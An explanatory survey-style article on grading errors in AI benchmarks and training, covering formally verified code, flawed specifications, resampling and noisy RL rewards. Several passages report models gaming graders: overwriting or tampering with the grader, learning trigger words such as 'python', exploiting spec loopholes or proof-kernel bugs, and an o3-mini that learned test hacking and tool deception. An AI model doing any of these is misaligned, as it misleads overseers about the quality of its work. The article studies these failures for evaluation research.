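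All four controls and the AI review missed the two conversion errors in the SplitBench study. One conversion never graded the server that the agent had to set up, and in the other, a comment in the judge's code contained the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues think that a person who read the conversions carefully would have noticed both errors, and they recommend that any benchmark that adopts SplitBench without running its own attacks have its conversions read this way.

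## Programs submitted with proofs of correctness

SplitBench's judge, like any test suite, checks a program only on inputs that somebody chose. An AI system can instead submit a program together with a proof that it works on every input. The grader supplies a formal specification, made up of a precondition that the input is guaranteed to meet and a postcondition that the output must meet. A checker then accepts or rejects the program and proof together. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from an informal description.

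### A square root with its proof

Here is a slow but exact integer square root in Dafny, one of the verifiers that pass logical formulas to an automatic solver:

```dafny
method Isqrt(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 0;
  while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
    invariant r >= 0 && r * r <= n
    decreases n - r * r
  {
    r := r + 1;
  }
}
```

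The grader writes the first three lines, with the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. The model writes everything between the outer braces. The program counts up from 0 until the square of the next number is larger than `n`, so for 15 it stops at 3.

Dafny can't run the loop for every `n`, so the model also has to supply an invariant, like the bounds in the proof of Python's exact `isqrt`. Dafny and its solver then check four things:

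1. **The invariant holds at the start.** At that point `r` is 0, and 0 ≤ n by the precondition.
2. **Each round preserves it.** The loop body runs only if (r + 1)² ≤ n. It then adds 1 to `r`, so the new `r` satisfies r² ≤ n.
3. **The invariant implies the postcondition.** The loop stops when its condition is false, which means n < (r + 1)². The invariant supplies the other half, r² ≤ n.
4. **The loop stops.** The whole number n − r² gets smaller in every round, and the invariant keeps it from falling below 0.

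If the model had left `r * r <= n` out of the invariant, Dafny would have rejected the program even though the code is correct, because after this loop Dafny can assume only that the invariant holds and the loop condition is false. A test suite would not reject correct code because of an incomplete invariant.

Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but Verus checks Rust programs, whose integers have a fixed size. Verus would reject a direct translation of this loop to unsigned 64-bit integers because, for inputs of (2³² − 1)² or more, the program computes (2³²)² = 2⁶⁴, which is 1 too large to fit. The model could compare `r + 1` with `n / (r + 1)` instead, but the proof would then have to cover division. In Lean, the program is a function and the proof is a separate theorem, such as `isqrt_correct`, which the kernel checks.

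The grader has to prevent the candidate from changing the specification, as Comparator does for theorems. Bursuc and colleagues stopped models from replacing a postcondition with `true` and rejected commands such as `assume(false)`, which lets a verifier prove anything. In Lean, a candidate can also use the axiom of choice to define the square root as "some number that meets the specification", then tell the compiler to run unrelated code in its place. The theorem is then true of the definition but not of the code that runs. The grader in *Vero*, a benchmark of whole software repositories (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), uses fixed rules and an AI judge to look for this.

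### Success rates in three languages

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications from sources such as programming exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the languages easier to compare by using the same specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three. The grader supplies the specification in both benchmarks.

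| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Vericoding benchmark, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The order is the same in every row. In Dafny, the solver fills in much of the proof, and numbers behave as they do in mathematics. Verus also uses a solver, but the model has to deal with overflow and Rust's memory rules, and has fewer examples to learn from. In Lean, the model has to construct the proof explicitly. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models also do worse in Lean because the Lean they trained on was mostly mathematics. The experimental setup may also have contributed, since a person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, while the models got feedback only five times.

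Models do better if they start from a finished Dafny program and only have to add the invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7%.

### What the newest results measure

Scores in Lean have risen sharply since 2025, but they come from different tasks. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 problems, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161. Both can test a model on writing the specification as well as the program and proof, but many researchers test only some of these steps.

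*P³* (2026) is a planning method in which the model receives the specification and writes the program and proof. EasyProver, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), was given fixed statements about programs to prove or refute. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) ran three AI agents on the full CLEVER benchmark. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called VCG on programming-contest problems from VeriContest, where the model also has to write the specification.

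| Benchmark and source | Who writes the specification? | What else the AI system must produce | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, best original result | Given | Proof | 4.9% |
| VERINA, *P³* | Given | Program and proof | 74.6% |
| VERINA, Ganguly and colleagues | Given | Proof or refutation | 100% |
| Translated Rust programs, Ganguly and colleagues | Given | Proof or refutation | 52.7% |
| Vero, Ye and colleagues | Given | Programs and proofs for a whole repository | 27 of 43 |
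| CLEVER, best original result | The AI system | Program and proofs | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | The AI system | Program and proofs | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest, Vempaty and colleagues | The AI system | Program and proof | 7.8% of attempts |

A refutation also counts as a success on VERINA, so the 100% score does not mean that all 189 programs are correct. In 2025 the company Harmonic settled 183 of the statements, proving 160 and refuting 23. Those 23 were false as written because of a mistake in either the program or the specification.

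Ganguly and colleagues' harder test uses Rust programs that software translated into Lean. The proofs have to handle fixed-size numbers, array bounds and loops that the translator generated. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those specifying a program's full contract. An AI agent wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

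When the model writes both the program and the proof, it can choose a program that is easy to prove. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0% on VERINA when it planned the two together, compared with 60.8% when it wrote the program first. If the specification defines the right answer with a formula that Lean can run, the model can submit a copy of the formula as its program. *WybeCoder* (2026), which requires step-by-step programs with loops, uses a language model to detect such copying.

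Larger projects are harder because one module's proof depends on facts about others. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in Vero but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The specifications it missed tended to depend on a few shared invariants it had not found.

### When the model writes the specification

CLEVER gives the model a problem in English and hides a reference specification. The model writes its own specification and must prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. It then writes a program and must prove that the program meets the reference specification.

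This makes the score depend heavily on the reference. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. One recurrent mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For a square root of integers, the difference would be:

```lean
∀ n : Int, 0 ≤ n ∧ r n * r n ≤ n    -- wrong
∀ n : Int, 0 ≤ n → r n * r n ≤ n    -- right
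```

The first line requires every integer to be at least 0, so no program can satisfy it. The second requires r² ≤ n only when n is not negative.

Thirteen more problems had a sound reference specification, but their English descriptions allowed other readings. For example, a specification that sets the square root of negative numbers to 0, as Mathlib does, is not equivalent to one that leaves the result for those inputs unspecified, even though both fit the usual definition. The equivalence test would reject whichever differed from the reference. The test can also wrongly accept a specification, because any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. This happened on two of the flawed problems.

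Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three agents, succeeded on 59 problems by CLEVER's rules. It succeeded on 151 when its own specification only had to be a valid reading of the English and its program only had to meet that specification. The figure of 59 is too low because of the flawed references. The figure of 151 may be too high because it relies on the agent's own judgment of its specifications, although the researchers inspected its arguments.

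### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed reference specifications, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right. For example, a sorting specification that requires only a sorted output accepts a program that always returns an empty list. Requiring the output to contain the same set of values as the input excludes that program, but not one that drops duplicates. The specification must also require each value to appear the same number of times as in the input.

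A researcher can find such gaps by testing the specification. Running a correct program supplies right outputs, and running known wrong programs, such as mutants, supplies wrong ones. A good postcondition accepts the first group and rejects the second. For the input 3, 1, 3, the three versions give these results:

| Output | Correct verdict | Sorted | Sorted, same set of values | Sorted, same values and counts |
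|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Empty list | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 1, 3 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 3, 1, 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The tests check the specification, and the proof shows that the program meets it. A specification, like a program, can pass every test and still be wrong. Some postconditions can't be executed as written. For example, checking "every s with s² ≤ n is at most r" directly would mean trying infinitely many values of s, but the equivalent n < (r + 1)² takes one comparison.

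VeriContest uses a method of this kind called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues applied it to VCG, a system that had produced 1,545 fully verified programs on VeriContest. Of these, 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain the failures, but so could mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests. Of the 1,316 programs that passed, only 535 (41%) also passed the checks on their preconditions and postconditions. Many of the others may be correct, but they were proved against specifications that did not adequately capture the problem.

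A specification can also be missing. When Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier Dafny system with Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's HumanEval solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition. Dafny had checked those solutions for properties such as termination, but not that they always returned the right answer. The paper's headline comparison of 99.1% with 1.9% overstates the problem, because the 1.9% counts only postconditions that refer to a named definition in a separate specification file, which a useful postcondition doesn't have to do.

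Tests do not find every bad specification. Sosso and colleagues cite a study in which property-based testing flagged 18 of CLEVER's problems, 16 of them for weak postconditions. Their own audit found far more, with 80 flawed references. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. The models had solved these tasks as written, so they had not cheated.

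### What the lean-zip proof covered

In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved theorems about it. One main theorem states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author set a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105 million runs.

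It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

- **A denial of service in the archive reader.** A ZIP file states how large its contents are. The reader passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered the archive reader.
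- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more than that. Any Lean program that reads a file with such a size could trigger the error, because the runtime is part of the trusted code.

Neither fault contradicts the compression theorem. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The theorem does not specify how the decompressor should handle damaged data or data from another program. According to kirancodes.me, lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and checksums, so this theorem is not its whole specification.

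The absence of memory errors is only weak evidence that the proofs were useful. Lean's type system and array-bounds checks prevent many such errors even in code without theorems, and the Claude agent gave the type system much of the credit. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory faults, so they might have missed a wrong answer.

### What remains hard to specify

A program's connections to the outside world are hard to specify. A full specification of the archive reader would have to describe files, available memory and the right response to every kind of damaged archive. A full specification of the Django "Save as new" button would have to describe web pages and user permissions, whereas a test can log in as one user and check whether the button appears. Ganguly and colleagues kept to functions that take simple data and return a result, leaving out programs with stateful interfaces,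 hash tables and several other common features. Vero has no concurrent protocols because existing formal versions were too hard to move into a Lean project of moderate size.

Ordinary postconditions also don't limit running time. For 4503599761588224, the Dafny loop takes 67,108,864 rounds and Python's exact algorithm takes only a handful, but both meet the same specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents replaced an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm.

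One remedy is to use a slow program as the specification for a fast one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrite Lean functions and prove that the new version gives the same result as the old one on every input. Running both versions shows which is faster. The agents produced verified improvements for 156 of VERINA's 189 programs. But the new version must also reproduce any bugs in the old one.

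Large existing projects rarely have formal specifications. For the 30 Python repositories in Vero, AI agents drafted specifications from the documentation and tests, and people reviewed them. The agents also translated the code into Lean, so a proof applies to the translation and not to the Python project. To check that translations matched the originals, Ganguly and colleagues ran each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same test inputs and kept only pairs whose outputs matched. Their claim that the verified program behaves like the original therefore still depends on tests.

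## What grading errors do to scores and to training

Weak tests and weak specifications both cause grading errors, and how far these errors distort a score depends on how good the candidates are. Let $s$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $a$ the chance that the grader passes a wrong candidate, and $b$ the chance that it fails a correct one. Correct candidates add $s(1-b)$ to the pass rate and wrong ones add $(1-s)a$, so the observed pass rate is

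$$P = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

and the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

$$w = \frac{(1-s)a}{s(1-b) + (1-s)a}$$

Here are the results for a grader with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$:

| Candidates that are correct ($s$) | Observed pass rate ($P$) | Accepted candidates that are wrong ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 2% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 10% | 27% | 67% |
| 1% | 20.7% | 96% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, and it accepts a fifth of wrong candidates. When only 1% of candidates are correct, the wrong ones it accepts far outnumber the correct ones.

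The pass rate is too high when $s$ is below $a/(a+b)$, which is two-thirds here, and too low when $s$ is above it. The errors also multiply the gap between two models by $1-a-b$, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7. This assumes that both models have the same $a$ and $b$, which is often false.

Published figures for the share of passing patches that are wrong, such as Yu and colleagues' 19.8% for SWE-bench Verified, are values of $w$, not $a$. Calculating $a$ also requires a count of the wrong patches that failed the original tests. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests and another 2,184 failed only the new tests. If all of these were wrong, there were 6,143 wrong patches in total, and $a$ was about 36%. A weaker agent with the same $a$ would have a larger share of wrong patches among its passes.

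### Generating until something passes

A developer with an automatic grader can let a model keep trying until a candidate passes. On a single task, $s$ is the chance that any one attempt is correct. If the attempts are independent, a candidate accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct candidate after at most $N$ attempts, which in the notation used here is

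$$(1-w)\left(1-(1-P)^N\right)$$

The second factor approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the chance of success cannot exceed $1-w$. In the last row of the table, one attempt produces an accepted correct candidate 0.9% of the time and an accepted wrong one 19.8% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, these figures rise to 4.3% and 94.7%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) graded programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some of these models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single ungraded attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

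Stroebl and colleagues also explain why results get worse with more attempts across a whole benchmark, even though $w$ is constant on each task. They divided HumanEval into easy and hard tasks and estimated the rates for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks were easy, and the model solved these on 87% of attempts. It solved the hard ones on 13% of attempts. The tests passed a quarter of wrong programs and no correct program failed. With these rates, $w$ is 3.6% on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. The results for the whole benchmark would be:

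| Maximum attempts | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The model finishes most easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. The third attempt adds 2.8 points of correct programs and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts.

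In the experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is set high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. For some model families, the damage grew much more slowly with extra attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit.

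If a proof checker has no false accepts ($a = 0$), a false reject only makes another attempt necessary. False rejects do more harm when the grader also accepts some wrong programs, because each rejection of a correct program gives a wrong one another chance to pass. Suppose half of all attempts are correct ($s = 0.5$) and the grader accepts 20% of wrong programs ($a = 0.2$). Raising the share of correct programs it rejects, $b$, from 0.1 to 0.5 then increases the share of accepted programs that are wrong, $w$, from 18% to 29%.

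#### Later tests of the argument

Iyengar confirmed that $a$ depends on the model. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, one of the weakest, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but that result was about $w$, which was higher for weaker models. Both findings can be true. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests never fail a correct program, then $w$ is 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one, even though the strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass. This may be because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. A value of $a$ measured on an older model may therefore be too low for a newer, stronger one.

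Differences in difficulty between tasks also limit how many of them repeated attempts can solve, even with a perfect grader. On a 128-problem sample of MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts per problem. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

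Iyengar's main reply to the 2024 paper is that a developer can choose how to grade as well as how many attempts to make. For one coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored each patch and the developer could set the passing score. With one attempt per task, requiring a score of 0.5 reduced the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was better.

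Adding graders helps only if it reduces the ratio $a/(1-b)$, which determines $w$ for a given $s$. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language-model judge with a majority vote of nine. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, the vote raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the vote added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 attempts.

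### Random errors in training

In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so what matters is the difference, $1-a-b$, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for a simplified model in which every answer is either good or bad. Written for the share of correct answers, it is

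$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}\,s^2(1-s)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $a+b$ is less than 1, accuracy rises towards 100%, only more slowly than with a perfect grader. If $a+b$ equals 1, accuracy drifts, and if it exceeds 1, accuracy falls to zero.

The equation assumes random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the answer that the model can learn to include or avoid. The table combines their results with others from Cai and colleagues and from studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

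| Model | Task | Grading error | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Random: wrong verdicts on 40% of questions | 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors | Gupta and Joshi |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Random: wrong verdicts on 30% of questions | Collapse | Gupta and Joshi |
| OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B | Decimal arithmetic | Random: 20% or 50% of wrong answers pass, or of correct ones fail | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy | Egashira and colleagues |
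| OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B | Decimal arithmetic | Systematic: correct answers in English fail | Much slower learning | Egashira and colleagues |
| OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B | Decimal arithmetic | Systematic: any answer containing "Certainly" passes | Accuracy stalls below its normal level | Egashira and colleagues |
| OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B | Decimal arithmetic | Systematic: any answer containing "python" passes | Collapse to nearly zero | Egashira and colleagues |
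| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 20% of wrong answers pass; 5% or 45% of correct ones fail, depending on format | 17.6%, compared with 20.3% before training | Cai and colleagues |
| Phi-4-mini | LeetCode programming problems | The model can overwrite the grader | 99.9% of attempts tamper with it; 1.2% solve the problem | Gupta and Joshi |

The random-error experiments broadly support the equation, but the Llama collapse doesn't fit it, because $1-a-b$ is still 0.4 with 30% of verdicts wrong. Real training also has a limited budget and often a penalty for moving far from the original model, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. In code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, the score was 20.8 without errors. With $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

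The equation also does not explain a result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewards unrelated to correctness, for which $1-a-b$ is zero, raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%. The gains did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo models. The difference between models matters for the other results too, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

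If the errors are random and a researcher knows their rates, simple algebra can undo them. Cai and colleagues replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers ($a = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($b = 0.1$), the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. Correct answers then get an average reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction has to be applied after GRPO rescales the rewards, because the rescaling would otherwise cancel it. A second version of the correction needs only $b$, which the researchers estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to another grader. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also assumes that error rates depend only on whether the answer is correct.

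Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on the format-dependent errors in the table, which broke this assumption. Each correction brought the average above 31%. They report 17.6% for the uncorrected run, which means that training made the model worse, even though $1-a-b$ was positive for every format. Gupta and Joshi report 20.4% for what appears to be the same run, which would mean that training made almost no difference.

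### Errors that a model can learn

A model can often learn to avoid systematic false rejections. When a grader failed every correct answer written in English, Qwen started answering in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

A systematic false accept lets the model earn reward without a correct answer. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader passed any number close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, nearly every answer passed, which left the models almost nothing to learn from.

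The two trigger words led to different outcomes because the models learned more than the word. Models that learned "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, while those that learned "python" wrote code, which was never run, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues predict which will happen by averaging the advantages that a perfect grader would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. A common trigger leads to collapse if this average is negative, as with "python", and usually to a plateau if it is positive. A rare trigger can spread along with the correct answers it accompanies if its average is positive, but tends to die out if it is negative.

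The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. Halving the range of nearly right numbers that the grader accepted, by keeping only those on one side of the true answer, lowered the initial error rate but made the final accuracy worse. The one-sided reward probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect grader on every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

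These experiments used arithmetic with grading errors that the researchers had designed. The evidence from real code graders is more mixed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original MBPP tests passed about 15% of the programs that stricter tests failed, though inspection found only about half of those to be wrong. Training on the original tests raised the reward by about 8 points without improving accuracy on other problems. But the share of false accepts did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to seek out gaps in the tests.

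Graders that a model can overwrite are more dangerous, because one trick works on every task. In another study from the survey, two of eight models learned to tamper with the grader through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of those solutions involved tampering, but two of the six models began tampering within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

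#### Whether exploitation spreads to other behaviour

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere. It compares two versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One learned to hack the unit tests and the other served as a baseline. "Tool deception", in which a model misleads people about its use of tools, became more common in the version that hacked the tests and less common in the baseline.

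The result suggests that learned cheating can spread, but it comes from one family of models and one measure of behaviour. The paper claims only that reward hacking causes "some" misaligned behaviours. Bad rewards can also do wider damage without teaching a model to cheat. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with noisy rewards cut its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

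### Rare kernel bugs under heavy search

For Lean's kernel, $a$ is close to zero on ordinary proofs. But $w$ depends on how $a$ compares with $s$, and $s$ can be even smaller. Suppose an AI system is working on an open problem, and each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a correct proof and a one-in-100-million chance of exploiting a kernel bug. A proof that the kernel accepts then has about a 91% chance of being false. If the theorem is false, $s$ is zero and every accepted proof is false, however small $a$ is.

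Heavy search also makes rare events likely. If one attempt in a million triggers a bug, an audit of 10,000 proofs would have a 1% chance of including such an attempt. A training run like DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, with 8,192 proofs per round, would have a 98% chance of producing at least one within 500 rounds. An AI system that deliberately looks for bugs, as people had models do in the summer of 2026, could find one much sooner.

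If a false proof passes, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. When only one of 32 attempts at a theorem is accepted, that attempt gets an advantage of +5.6, compared with +1 for each accepted attempt when 16 pass. The largest advantages therefore go to rare successes on hard theorems, where a false accept is most likely to be the only success.

Egashira and colleagues found that rare, harmful triggers tend to die out, which is some reason for optimism. But their models could also earn rewards by solving the problems, and correct answers displaced the trigger. When a model cannot prove a theorem, it has no correct proofs to displace a false one. Gupta and Joshi report that models with access to the grader learn to tamper with it most readily when honest rewards are scarce. None of these experiments trained a model against a faulty kernel, so the comparison is indirect. A kernel bug would also be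 more useful to a model than most gaps in a test suite, because a proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem. A model that learned to write one could raise $a$ from one in a million to nearly 1 during a single training run.
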